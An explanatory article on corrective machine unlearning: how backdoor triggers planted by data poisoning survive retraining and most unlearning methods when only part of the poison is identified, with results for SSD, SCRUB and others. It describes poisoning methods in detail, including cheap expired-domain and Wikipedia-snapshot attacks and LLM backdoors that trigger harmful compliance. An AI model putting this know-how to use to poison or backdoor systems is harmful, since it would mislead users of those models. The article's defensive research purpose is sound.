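# Removing a poison trigger from a trained model when only part of the poisoned data is known

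## The problem: a poisoned model and an incomplete list of the poison

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered examples to a machine-learning model's training set. A backdoor attack is a kind of data poisoning in which the altered examples train the model to give an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so its owner has little reason to suspect an attack.

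Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning the poisoned examples seems like the natural remedy for a backdoor, but the owner will usually find only some of them. The rest stay in the data that everyone believes to be clean.

### The BadNets attack

In *BadNets*, the standard example of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a small network that reads handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, lit up a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner (which is always dark in the ordinary images), gave the copies a wrong label and retrained the network. They did this for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error rate on ordinary images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above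 that of a network trained without the poisoned copies, and was sometimes slightly lower. On images with the lit pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

Testing the model on held-out clean images doesn't expose this, because none of them carries the trigger. Gu and colleagues also showed that the attack works outside the toy setting. They trained a traffic-sign detector to label stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In that kind of network, they found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, an early hint that a backdoor might sit in a small, findable part of a model.

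Their attacker was a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training process and can change any setting. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, kept the trigger but gave the attacker control of only the data. They turned 0.3% of the pixels white at the bottom right of some training images and changed those images' labels to class zero. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so the trigger is about three white pixels. Class zero is "airplane", so a frog with the trigger goes into the training set labeled as an airplane. After training, the network still classified 90.52% of ordinary test images correctly.

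CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Suppose the attacker poisons 500 of them, or 1%. The owner later checks a random 5,000 images carefully and finds the 50 poisoned ones expected in a sample of that size. Removing them leaves 49,950 images, 450 of which still have the white pixels and the wrong label. The poisoned share has fallen from 1% to 0.9%.

### Why the list stays incomplete

An attacker can poison part of a large training dataset for little money. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can serve any picture from the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or some 40,000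 out of about 400 million.

Far fewer are enough to do damage. To avoid harming anyone, Carlini and colleagues swapped pictures in their own local copy of the dataset, then trained a model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the data, they made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second test, with the same number, they made a filter for unsafe images flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time. Both tests aimed at particular pictures and planted no general trigger, so they don't show how many poisoned images a BadNets backdoor would need, but they make it hard to argue that web data is too big to poison.

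Wikipedia has a different weakness. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but training sets use periodic snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits a page just before it is copied, the edit stays in that snapshot even if someone reverts it on the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way. The estimate leaves out rate limits and IP address bans, which they expected would keep a real attacker below that figure. They also searched two image datasets for traces of the expired-domain attack and found no sign that anyone had used it. Their work is therefore evidence that poisoning is feasible, but it doesn't establish how often poisoning happens.

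People used to assume that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of a language model's training data, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor works if the model produces gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

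The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents make up 0.00016% of the training tokens (word fragments). Souly and colleagues also found that success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

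This result may not generalise. In its post on the study, Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The team didn't test whether they survive the training that turns a raw language model into a commercial assistant. In a separate experiment, with a trigger that switches the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Still, if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, a partial clean-up can achieve very little. A filter that catches 70% of 1,000 planted documents leaves 300, which is more than the 250 that sufficed. The pattern looks similar in small image classifiers, where Goel and colleagues found the same trends with 100 poisoned images out of 50,000 as with 500.

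Nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of images by hand to catch every poisoned one, and the automatic checks have drawbacks. The simplest defence against the expired-domain attack is a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of each file that changes if even one bit is altered. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of a dataset of 3.3 million images with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprint. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, many of which had presumably only been resized or re-encoded. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check. Neither kind of fingerprint helps if the image was already poisoned when the curators first collected it.

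White pixels in a fixed corner are also about the easiest trigger to notice. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes later attacks that are much harder to see, including WaNets, whose triggers people can't perceive, and an attack that uses a second model to generate the triggers.

The owner can probably sometimes use the poison she has found to track down the rest. But Goel and colleagues cite results from learning theory which suggest that this may be impossible when the identified set is small, the data have many dimensions and the manipulation is subtle. In their experiments, each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the owner in the running setting has at most a few hundred examples of poison to learn from. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, assume that identifying every attack is unrealistic and build their method for the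 case where some poison stays hidden.

### From privacy to correction

Unlearning is older than this problem, and it was first proposed for security as well as privacy. Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* gives the example of an attacker who feeds crafted data to an anomaly detector, which must then forget the data to be safe again. But most later work grew out of privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete her records, the company has to remove their influence from its models too. The company knows exactly which records to forget, and the ideal outcome is a model indistinguishable from one trained without them.

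Goel and colleagues named the poisoning case corrective machine unlearning and defined it formally. The training set $S_{tr}$ contains the poisoned examples $S_m$, of which a subset $S_f$ has been identified, so $S_f \subseteq S_m \subset S_{tr}$. The original model $M_o$ was trained on $S_{tr}$. A corrective unlearning method takes $M_o$, $S_{tr}$ and $S_f$ and returns a new model $M_u$. It is not given a list of the unidentified poisoned examples or any description of the attack beyond the identified ones. Goel and colleagues also want methods to handle other kinds of corruption, including mislabelled data that share no trigger pattern.

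The new model has two objectives to meet. Let $\mathcal{D}_m$ be the set of inputs on which the attack does harm, which for a backdoor means every input that carries the trigger. Then, for an input $x$ with correct label $y$,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} = \Pr[M_u(x) = y \mid x \in \mathcal{D}_m], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{retain}} = \Pr[M_u(x) = y \mid x \notin \mathcal{D}_m].$$

The experimenters measure two accuracies on test images that the model has never seen. The first is the clean-label accuracy on triggered inputs, which is how often the model calls the frog with the white pixels a frog. The second is the accuracy on all other inputs, which falls if unlearning has damaged the model.

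The first objective requires the edited model to give triggered inputs their correct label. Schoepf and colleagues call this full repair "healing". If the model labels the triggered frog "truck", the attacker no longer gets "airplane", but the label is still wrong and the edit gets no credit.

Goel and colleagues judge a method by how quickly the two accuracies rise as the owner finds more of the poison. They call the identified share, $|S_f|/|S_m|$, the fraction of the manipulated set used for unlearning. A shorter name is the discovery rate. In the running example it is 50 out of 500, or 10%. One suggested measure is the discovery rate at which a method reaches, say, 90% of the clean-label accuracy that retraining would give if the owner had found all the poison. Schoepf and colleagues later added the extreme case of a single identified example.

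All of this assumes that $S_f$ is a uniform random sample of $S_m$. That holds if the owner finds her 50 images by checking a random tenth of the data and misses none. It is less obvious for the other routes to discovery that Goel and colleagues mention, such as tip-offs and automated defences. A tip-off might expose only the poison from one website, and a detector will tend to find the most conspicuous examples. This may matter little with one fixed trigger, since every poisoned image has the same white pixels, but if an attacker uses several triggers, the owner could have no examples of some of them. The definition also assumes that everything in $S_f$ is poisoned. Goel and colleagues left false alarms to future work.

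The definition differs from privacy unlearning in its goal. Private records are usually accurate, so removing them tends to make a model a little worse, which is acceptable when the goal is privacy. Removing the influence of poisoned records should instead make the model better on triggered inputs, because those records are wrong. This rules out some privacy methods. For example, pushing the model towards random answers on the forgotten examples will not teach it to label a triggered frog as a frog rather than an airplane.

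The reference standard changes as well. For privacy, retraining from scratch without the records to be forgotten is the perfect answer, and its only drawback is the computation it takes. If the owner in the example retrains without the known poison, 450 of the remaining 49,950 images still carry the trigger, and the new model learns the backdoor again. The right comparison is a model trained without any of the 500 poisoned images, written $A(S_{tr} \setminus S_m)$, where $A$ is the training procedure. An experimenter who planted the poison can train that model, but the owner can't because they don't know which other 450 images to remove.

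Finally, there is no privacy to protect. It doesn't matter if an outsider can work out that a poisoned frog was once in the training set, so a corrective method only has to make the model give the right answers. It needs no formal privacy guarantee and doesn't have to pass the audits that researchers run on privacy methods.

### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{tr}$ | whole training set | 50,000 images |
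| $S_m$ | all the poison | 500 |
| $S_f$ | identified poison, or forget set | 50 |
| $S_m \setminus S_f$ | hidden poison | 450 |
| $S_{tr} \setminus S_f$ | retain set | 49,950 |
| $\lvert S_f \rvert / \lvert S_m \rvert$ | discovery rate | 10% |

The original papers use the letter $\alpha$ for different things. In the main text of Goel and colleagues, it is the discovery rate. In *Potion*, it is the selection threshold of Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that shrinks the weights on which the identified poison depends disproportionately. The threshold sets how disproportionate that dependence must be before the method changes a weight. Goel and colleagues also use $\alpha$ for this threshold in their appendix, as well as for a setting of another method, SCRUB. They tried the value 0.1 for all three, so "$\alpha = 0.1$" can mean that the owner has found a tenth of the poison, or that the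 edit is about as aggressive as any they tried. From here on, $\alpha$ always means the selection threshold, and the discovery rate is written out.

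## Why retraining and most unlearning methods leave the trigger in place

Most unlearning methods train on the retain set to keep the model accurate during unlearning. This is harmless for privacy requests, where everything in the retain set should stay. But in the running example, the retain set still contains 450 poisoned images, so training on it teaches the model the trigger again.

Goel and colleagues tested five methods on this problem. Retraining, fine-tuning, SCRUB and Bad Teacher all train on the retain set, while Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks weights without training.

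### How the hidden poison gets back in

Retraining from scratch without the 50 known poisoned images leaves the other 450 in the training data, so the result is the same as if the attacker had poisoned 450 images instead of 500. For CIFAR-10, Goel and colleagues trained for 4,000 steps with 512 images in each, or about 41 passes over the data. The new network therefore trains on each of the 450 hidden images about 41 times, always with the label "airplane".

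Fine-tuning continues training the poisoned model with the 50 images left out. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, neural networks' tendency to forget what they learned from examples that no longer appear in training. In the benchmark, fine-tuning updated every layer for 1,000 steps, or about ten passes. But the hidden images are still in the training data, so the white pixels keep appearing. The poisoned model already classifies these images as airplanes, so its loss on them is low and the updates barely change the weights behind the trigger. If those weights start to change, the loss on the hidden images rises and later updates reverse the change.

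SCRUB (short for Scalable Remembering and Unlearning Unbound) adds explicit forgetting. It uses distillation, which means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the poisoned model $M_o$ and the student starts as a copy of it. SCRUB looks for a student $M$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S_{tr}\setminus S_f}\big[\mathrm{KL}(M_o(x)\,\|\,M(x)) + \ell(M(x),y)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in S_f}\big[\mathrm{KL}(M_o(x)\,\|\,M(x))\big].$$

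KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. The last term has a minus sign, so training pushes the student away from the teacher on the identified poison. The first two terms keep the student close to the teacher and to the given labels on the retain set. For a hidden triggered frog in the retain set, the teacher's output and the label are both "airplane", so both terms preserve the trigger.

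SCRUB alternates between forgetting and preserving. Goel and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps but used forgetting only in the first 200, because SCRUB's inventors recommend stopping it early. The remaining 800 steps only preserve what the model has learned, including from poisoned examples that haven't been identified. Forgetting also moves the model away from the wrong label, such as "airplane", without showing it that the right one is "frog", so the model could switch to any of CIFAR-10's eight other wrong labels.

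Bad Teacher trains a student model with two teachers. On the identified poison, the student imitates a randomly initialised network, and on the retain set it imitates the poisoned model. So 50 triggered images train the student to answer randomly, while 450 train it to answer "airplane". Even if the 50 had the stronger effect, random answers would be right only about a tenth of the time on CIFAR-10.

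### The benchmark results

Goel and colleagues used ResNet-9, a small nine-layer network, for CIFAR-10 and the much larger WideResNet-28x10 for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. They poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 of the 50,000 training images (0.2%, 1% or 2%) and varied the discovery rate from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. They repeated the runs with three random seeds and measured how often the models gave triggered test images their correct labels.

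With 1% of the data poisoned, retraining brought no improvement until the discovery rate reached 80%. At that rate, the owner has found 400 poisoned images and missed 100. Those 100 make up only 0.2% of the training set, but the smallest attack in the benchmark used the same number. Retraining gives the best result when the owner finds every poisoned image.

The other methods that train on the retain set also performed poorly up to 80% discovery. SCRUB did somewhat better than fine-tuning, but it removed the trigger only at high discovery rates and with particular settings. SSD restored clean-label accuracy from 10% discovery, so the 50 images in the running example would have been enough. The results were consistent whether 0.2% or 2% of the data was poisoned.

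| Method | Trigger at 1% poison | Accuracy change, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy change, CIFAR-100 | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | stays below 80% discovery | +0.75 | +0.23 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning | largely stays up to 80% | +0.97 | +0.40 | 10.5 |
| SCRUB | largely stays up to 80% | +0.69 | +0.09 | 16.9 |
| Bad Teacher | largely stays up to 80% | +0.29 | +0.02 | 33.2 |
| SSD | goes from 10% discovery | −8.94 | −3.25 | 1.8 |

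The accuracy changes are in percentage points on ordinary test images, averaged over the discovery rates. SSD lowers accuracy from 90.52% to about 81.6% on CIFAR-10, which nearly doubles the error rate, and from 73.79% to about 70.5% on CIFAR-100. Every method that leaves the trigger in place slightly improves accuracy on ordinary images, so an owner who checks only those images would rank SSD last.

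SSD's success also took a lot of tuning. For each result, Goel and colleagues picked the best of 50 combinations of settings, using a score that gives equal weight to accuracy on held-out data and to the share of identified poison whose predicted label changes. They describe the method as highly sensitive to these settings. They tested only one trigger, a fairly easy one. They also tried an attack that swaps labels between two classes without using a trigger, and SSD gave no improvement there.

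A second check used the poisoned training images themselves. The methods ranked in a similar order, and the model produced by SSD gave most of these images their correct labels. An owner might use such a model to relabel the poisoned images she has found instead of discarding them.

Later work supports the result for fine-tuning. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) includes fine-tuning as a baseline at corruption levels of 2%, 10% and 20%. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the trigger still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning, and ordinary accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

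*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the more surprising claim that its method, RELOAD, works for corrupted data when the owner has identified only 10% of it. RELOAD saves the gradient of the loss on the whole training set at the end of training, then subtracts the gradient on the retain set to work out what the deleted data contributed. It takes one step to undo that contribution, resets the weights most closely tied to the deleted data and fine-tunes on the retain set until training converges. If RELOAD does remove a white-pixel trigger, that needs explaining, because the fine-tuning would train the model on all 450 hidden images.

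### Medical images with two classes

Goel and colleagues repeated the poisoning test on PCam, a set of lymph-node scans that the model classifies by whether they show metastatic cancer. SCRUB did better here, as they expected, because with only two labels, a model that moves away from the wrong one must move towards the right one. Retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher still did badly until the owner had found most of the poison, while SSD again worked when the owner had found only a small share of it.

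Hidden poison can't fully explain SCRUB's failure on CIFAR-10. The PCam retain set also contained hidden poison, and SCRUB trained on it, yet the forgetting step was strong enough to change the model's answers on triggered images. Part of SCRUB's trouble with ten classes seems to be that it has no information about which of the other nine is correct. Retraining has no forgetting step, so the hidden poison is enough to explain its failure.

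### When the owner has found everything

These methods can fail even when the owner finds all the poison. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024; published at ICLR 2025), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example, and none of the methods removed all the attacks.

Three of the methods continue training on the clean remainder of the data: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning with random noise added to each update, and fine-tuning only the last three layers. A fourth resets those three layers and retrains them. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the poisoned examples, and NegGrad+ combines it with ordinary training on the rest. The last two methods are SCRUB and SSD. SSD is a dampening method, and it was tested only on images.

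Each method could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. That allowed ten epochs (full passes over the data) for the image model, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and one epoch for the language model, a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters fine-tuned on film reviews for ten epochs. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider 10% generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a large modern model is still a lot of money.

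Their first attack is indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to make the model worse at everything. The attacker chooses weights that perform badly, then alters some training images so that, at those weights, their gradients cancel the gradients from the clean images. If training reaches those weights, it has no gradient to move it away. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much the images could change, and they acknowledge that such an attack may not be realistic. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, after ten epochs of unlearning.

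| | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
| Retraining, last three layers | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The retraining benchmark is 89.24%. Fine-tuning the whole network gets fairly close to this, and at the largest dose recovers 17 of the roughly 20 points lost. Changing only the last three layers is worse than doing nothing, which suggests that much of the damage is in earlier layers. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduce the model's performance to chance. The rise from 69.62% to 84.15% with SCRUB is hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which calls the method a complete failure against this attack.

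Targeted poisoning aims at one particular test image and needs no trigger. The attacker makes small changes $\Delta_i$ to $P$ training images $x_i$, leaving their correct labels $y_i$ alone, so that

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_{\text{target}},\theta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The left-hand side is the gradient that would train the model $f$, with weights $\theta$, to give the target image the attacker's label $y_{\text{adv}}$. The right-hand side is the gradient from ordinary training on the altered images. If the two match, training on the altered images also trains the model to mislabel the target. Pawelczyk and colleagues altered 750 images, or 1.5% of the training set, and tried the attack on 100 targets. It worked on only about 30, so the unlearning results cover only those. No method removed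 the effect completely. Gradient ascent reduced it but lowered test accuracy by well over ten points.

### Gaussian poisoning

The third attack is new in this paper, and harmless. Pawelczyk and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to 1.5% of the training images, keep the labels as they are and store a copy of the noise. The model's predictions hardly change, but training leaves a faint statistical trace of the noise in the weights. To find it, they take the clean version $x_{\text{base}}$ of each altered image and compute the gradient $g_z$ of the loss with respect to the image's pixels. They then compare this gradient with the stored noise $\xi_z$:

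$$I_z=\frac{\langle g_z,\xi_z\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g_z\rVert},\qquad g_z=\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta;x_{\text{base}},y),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on the noise, the values of $I_z$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A mean away from zero is evidence that the model still depends on it.

In the poisoned image model the mean was −0.346. After fine-tuning with noisy updates it was −0.234, so about two thirds of the trace remained. Pawelczyk and colleagues also measure how well an auditor can tell the stored noise from fresh noise. At a 1% false alarm rate, she would recognise only 1% of the stored noise patterns after perfect unlearning. She recognises 2.8% before unlearning and still 2.8% after plain fine-tuning. Noisy fine-tuning lowers this to 1.5% and reduces accuracy by a few points. Gradient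 ascent lowers it to 1.8%, but test accuracy is then 62.1%, against 89.9% for a retrained model.

Auditors usually check unlearning with a membership inference test, which uses a model's loss on an example to guess whether it was in the training set. Most of the eight methods appeared to work on a standard version of that test. The Gaussian test needs only one trained model and takes about half a minute on the ResNet-18, so it is a practical way to catch methods that a weak audit would pass.

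However, this test detects traces of the poison, while the owner of a backdoored model cares about wrong answers. A model could keep a detectable trace and still classify every frog image containing the trigger correctly. The Gaussian results are therefore strong evidence against these methods as privacy tools, but only indirect evidence about whether they remove a trigger.

### Why clean data may not undo the damage

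Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two hypotheses about the failures. One is that poisoned data shifts a model's weights further than ordinary data does, so undoing its effect takes more steps than a 10% budget allows. They tested this with logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution, on image features from a ResNet-18. They compared the weights learned with and without 384 poisoned examples, then with and without 384 random clean ones. Removing the poisoned examples shifted the weights much more than removing the clean ones.

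The other hypothesis concerns direction. Perhaps poison moves the model along directions in which the gradients from clean data have almost no component, in which case any amount of clean training would leave that part of the shift alone. A linear model makes the idea easy to see. With weights $w$, the gradient of the loss on an example $(x,y)$ is a number times the input $x$ itself:

$$\nabla_w\,\ell(w\cdot x,\,y)=\ell'(w\cdot x,\,y)\,x.$$

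Suppose one pixel is dark, with value zero, in every clean image. In a linear model, the gradient for that pixel's weight is then always zero on clean images. If poisoned images with the pixel lit have given it a large weight, training on clean images won't change that weight unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights a little at each step. Real photographs don't have pixels that are always dark, and deep networks aren't linear, but something similar may happen with patterns that clean images rarely contain.

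Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the hypothesis on linear regression with 10,000 synthetic examples and 1,000 poisoned ones. They found that the direction the weights had to move to undo the poison was nearly at right angles to the direction clean gradients moved them. As a control, they removed 3,200 clean examples, enough to produce a shift of the same size, to check that distance alone didn't account for the result.

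The evidence for both hypotheses comes from models far simpler than the ones on which unlearning failed, and it doesn't fit the main results well. The regression experiment used indiscriminate poison, which plain fine-tuning on clean data largely repaired in the ResNet-18. If gradients from clean data couldn't repair the damage there, accuracy shouldn't have climbed back to 87%. The direction hypothesis may still be right for other kinds of poison. It implies, as Pawelczyk and colleagues point out, that a method has to use the poisoned examples to remove the poison completely. SSD uses them to choose which weights to change, but plain fine-tuning ignores them.

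### Whether the two studies conflict

SSD is the only method on which the studies seem to disagree. Goel and colleagues found that it removes the trigger when given a tenth of the poisoned data, while Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it fails even when given all of it. But the two studies tested different attacks. In Goel and colleagues' benchmark, every poisoned image has the same white pixels and the same false label, and they attribute SSD's success to a small number of weights that link the two. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' Gaussian attack, each poisoned image has its own random noise and its correct label, so there is no such link. They also attribute the discrepancy to the attacks and describe theirs as more adversarial.

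The settings may also have played a part. Goel and colleagues tried selection thresholds for SSD from 0.1 up to a million, while Pawelczyk and colleagues plot settings from 0 to 0.10, so the two ranges meet only at 0.1. Thresholds below that would select even weights that matter far less to the poison than to the rest of the data, which would probably break the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues also write in their caption that SSD changes more weights as the setting increases, but by their own formula it should change fewer, so the two groups may not have been varying the same parameter.

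So the results are compatible. SSD worked on white pixels but failed on Gaussian noise, which has no shared pattern, and each result is little evidence about the other kind of poison. Both studies also tested fine-tuning and SCRUB, and neither gives the owner much reason to trust those methods to remove a trigger.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) independently compared 23 unlearning methods, including SCRUB, Bad Teacher and SSD, on a common test platform. One of its six scenarios gives each method all the poisoned examples to forget. How well the methods removed the poison varied widely and, here too, depended heavily on the type of attack. Each method ran with the settings from its original paper, which makes the comparison even-handed but may understate what methods that are sensitive to their settings, such as SSD, can do after tuning.

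### Language models

In their experiment closest to the owner's problem, Pawelczyk and colleagues took 25,000 film reviews and gave false labels to the 355 training reviews that contain the trigger word "Disney". They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to state whether a review is positive or negative. This is a real backdoor, with a shared trigger and wrong labels, and each unlearning method was given all the poisoned reviews. None of the six methods they report on removed the backdoor, and they give no results for SCRUB or SSD. Resetting and retraining the last three layers reduced test accuracy to zero, probably because it destroyed the model's ability to produce text.

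Gaussian noise was also hard to remove from GPT-2 without reducing its accuracy. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned, an auditor who accepted a 10% false-alarm rate recognised 14.3% of the noise patterns before unlearning. Noisy fine-tuning cut this to 11%, close to the ideal 10%, but left accuracy at 81.4%, against 88.5% for a retrained model. The same method had reduced the image model's accuracy much less. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that a method that works on one task may not work on another, and that unlearning methods "currently provide limited benefit over retraining".

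Later work still repeats that conclusion, though more often by citing it than by replicating it. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely for language models, relies on the 2025 paper for its evidence on poisoning. It also explains why poison is a demanding test. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model derives from its training examples, so the model can stop reproducing the examples and still keep the behaviour.

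Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, report better results on larger models, with only part of the poison known. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 7,192 clean instruction-response pairs and 799 poisoned ones (about 10% of the total). Each poisoned instruction contained a trigger phrase, and its response was fluent science-fiction nonsense. RapidUn estimates how strongly each identified poisoned example affects the others and the clean data, and uses these estimates to set how much each one counts during unlearning. It then raises the loss on the poisoned examples and lowers it on the clean ones, changing only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original model.

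By their measurements, the trigger worked less often after RapidUn than after three other methods, including gradient ascent. This was true for both the trigger phrases used in training and related phrases new to the model, and the pattern was the same on Mistral-7B. On one dataset, RapidUn was 77 times faster than retraining on clean data. But it starts with a set of examples known to be clean, about three times as large as the set of identified poison. The owner in the running example has no such clean set. RapidUn never trains on hidden poison, so it avoids the problem that defeats retraining and fine-tuning in the image benchmark. The "Disney" experiment also avoids this problem, because it gave the methods all the poison. Neither experiment shows what happens when a language model has to unlearn a trigger while it is still being trained on hundreds of unidentified poisoned examples.

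## Finding and weakening the weights that carry the trigger

SSD was the only method in the benchmark that worked when a tenth of the poison was known. It estimates how much each weight matters for the identified poison and for the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter much more for the poison.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) designed the method in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* for deletion requests, not for poison. Large networks tend to memorise individual training examples, and some of their weights become highly specialised. Foster and colleagues reasoned that weakening these weights would remove what the model had learned about the deleted examples without changing the weights behind generally useful features. In their example, a model stops recognising Jane Smith but can still tell that a photograph shows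 a person.

SSD suits backdoors well because a triggered image of a frog still shows a frog, and the model has learned to recognise frogs from thousands of clean images. If SSD weakens the link between the white pixels and "airplane" but leaves the frog-recognising weights alone, the model should go back to predicting "frog", even though the edit doesn't use the correct labels.

### Measuring importance

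The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight moves slightly. SSD squares this gradient for each example and averages the squares. For weight $\theta_i$ and a set of examples $D$, the importance is

$$I_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial\,\ell(M_o(x),y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

The squaring has to come before the averaging because, at the end of training, a weight's gradients are positive for some examples and negative for others, and they roughly cancel. If two images have gradients of +0.3 and −0.3, their mean is zero, which makes the weight look irrelevant to both, but the mean of their squares is 0.09. However, squaring discards the sign, so importance doesn't distinguish a weight that raises the score for "airplane" from one that lowers it.

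These averages are the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 121 trillion entries for the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18. SSD keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight, so it ignores the joint effects of pairs of weights.

The measure came to unlearning from Elastic Weight Consolidation, which has the opposite aim of preventing forgetting. It penalises changes to weights that are important for an old task while the network learns a new one. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, explains that the diagonal of the Fisher information is a sensible guide to importance because it measures how much the network's output would change if each weight changed a little. Strictly, the Fisher information averages over all the labels the model might predict,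 weighted by their probabilities. The empirical version uses only the label in the dataset, which for a poisoned image is the attacker's. Researchers in optimisation have warned against this shortcut, but it needs only one gradient per image instead of one for every possible class.

### From zeroing weights to dampening them

Foster and colleagues build their rule from a crude one, which sets a weight to zero if its importance on the forget set is above zero. That would certainly make the model forget, but it would also destroy the model, because most weights have at least some importance for any given image.

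Their second version sets a weight to zero only if its importance on the forget set is more than $\alpha$ times its importance on the retain set. This spares the weights that both sets use, but it treats a weight just over the threshold the same as one a hundred times over it. To protect the model, an owner then has to set $\alpha$ very high, so the rule misses many of the weights she needs to change.

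The final version shrinks each selected weight according to how specialised it is. It also replaces the retain set with the whole training set. Let $r_i = I_i(S_f)/I_i(S_{tr})$ be the importance ratio and $\lambda$ a dampening constant. Then

$$\theta_i' = \begin{cases}\beta_i\,\theta_i & \text{if } r_i>\alpha\\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \beta_i=\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, I_i(S_{tr})}{I_i(S_f)},\,1\right)=\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{r_i},\,1\right).$$

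The cap at 1 prevents a large $\lambda$ from making weights grow.

Suppose a weight of 0.5 has importance 0.8 on the identified poison and 0.01 on the whole training set, a ratio of 80. With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, SSD selects the weight and multiplies it by $0.01/0.8=0.0125$, which leaves 0.00625. A weight with a ratio of 2 keeps its value. The table shows the result for a weight of 0.5 at other ratios, with the same threshold and two values of $\lambda$.

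| Importance ratio | New weight, $\lambda=1$ | New weight, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.045 | 0.455 |
| 80 | 0.00625 | 0.0625 |
| 800 | 0.000625 | 0.00625 |

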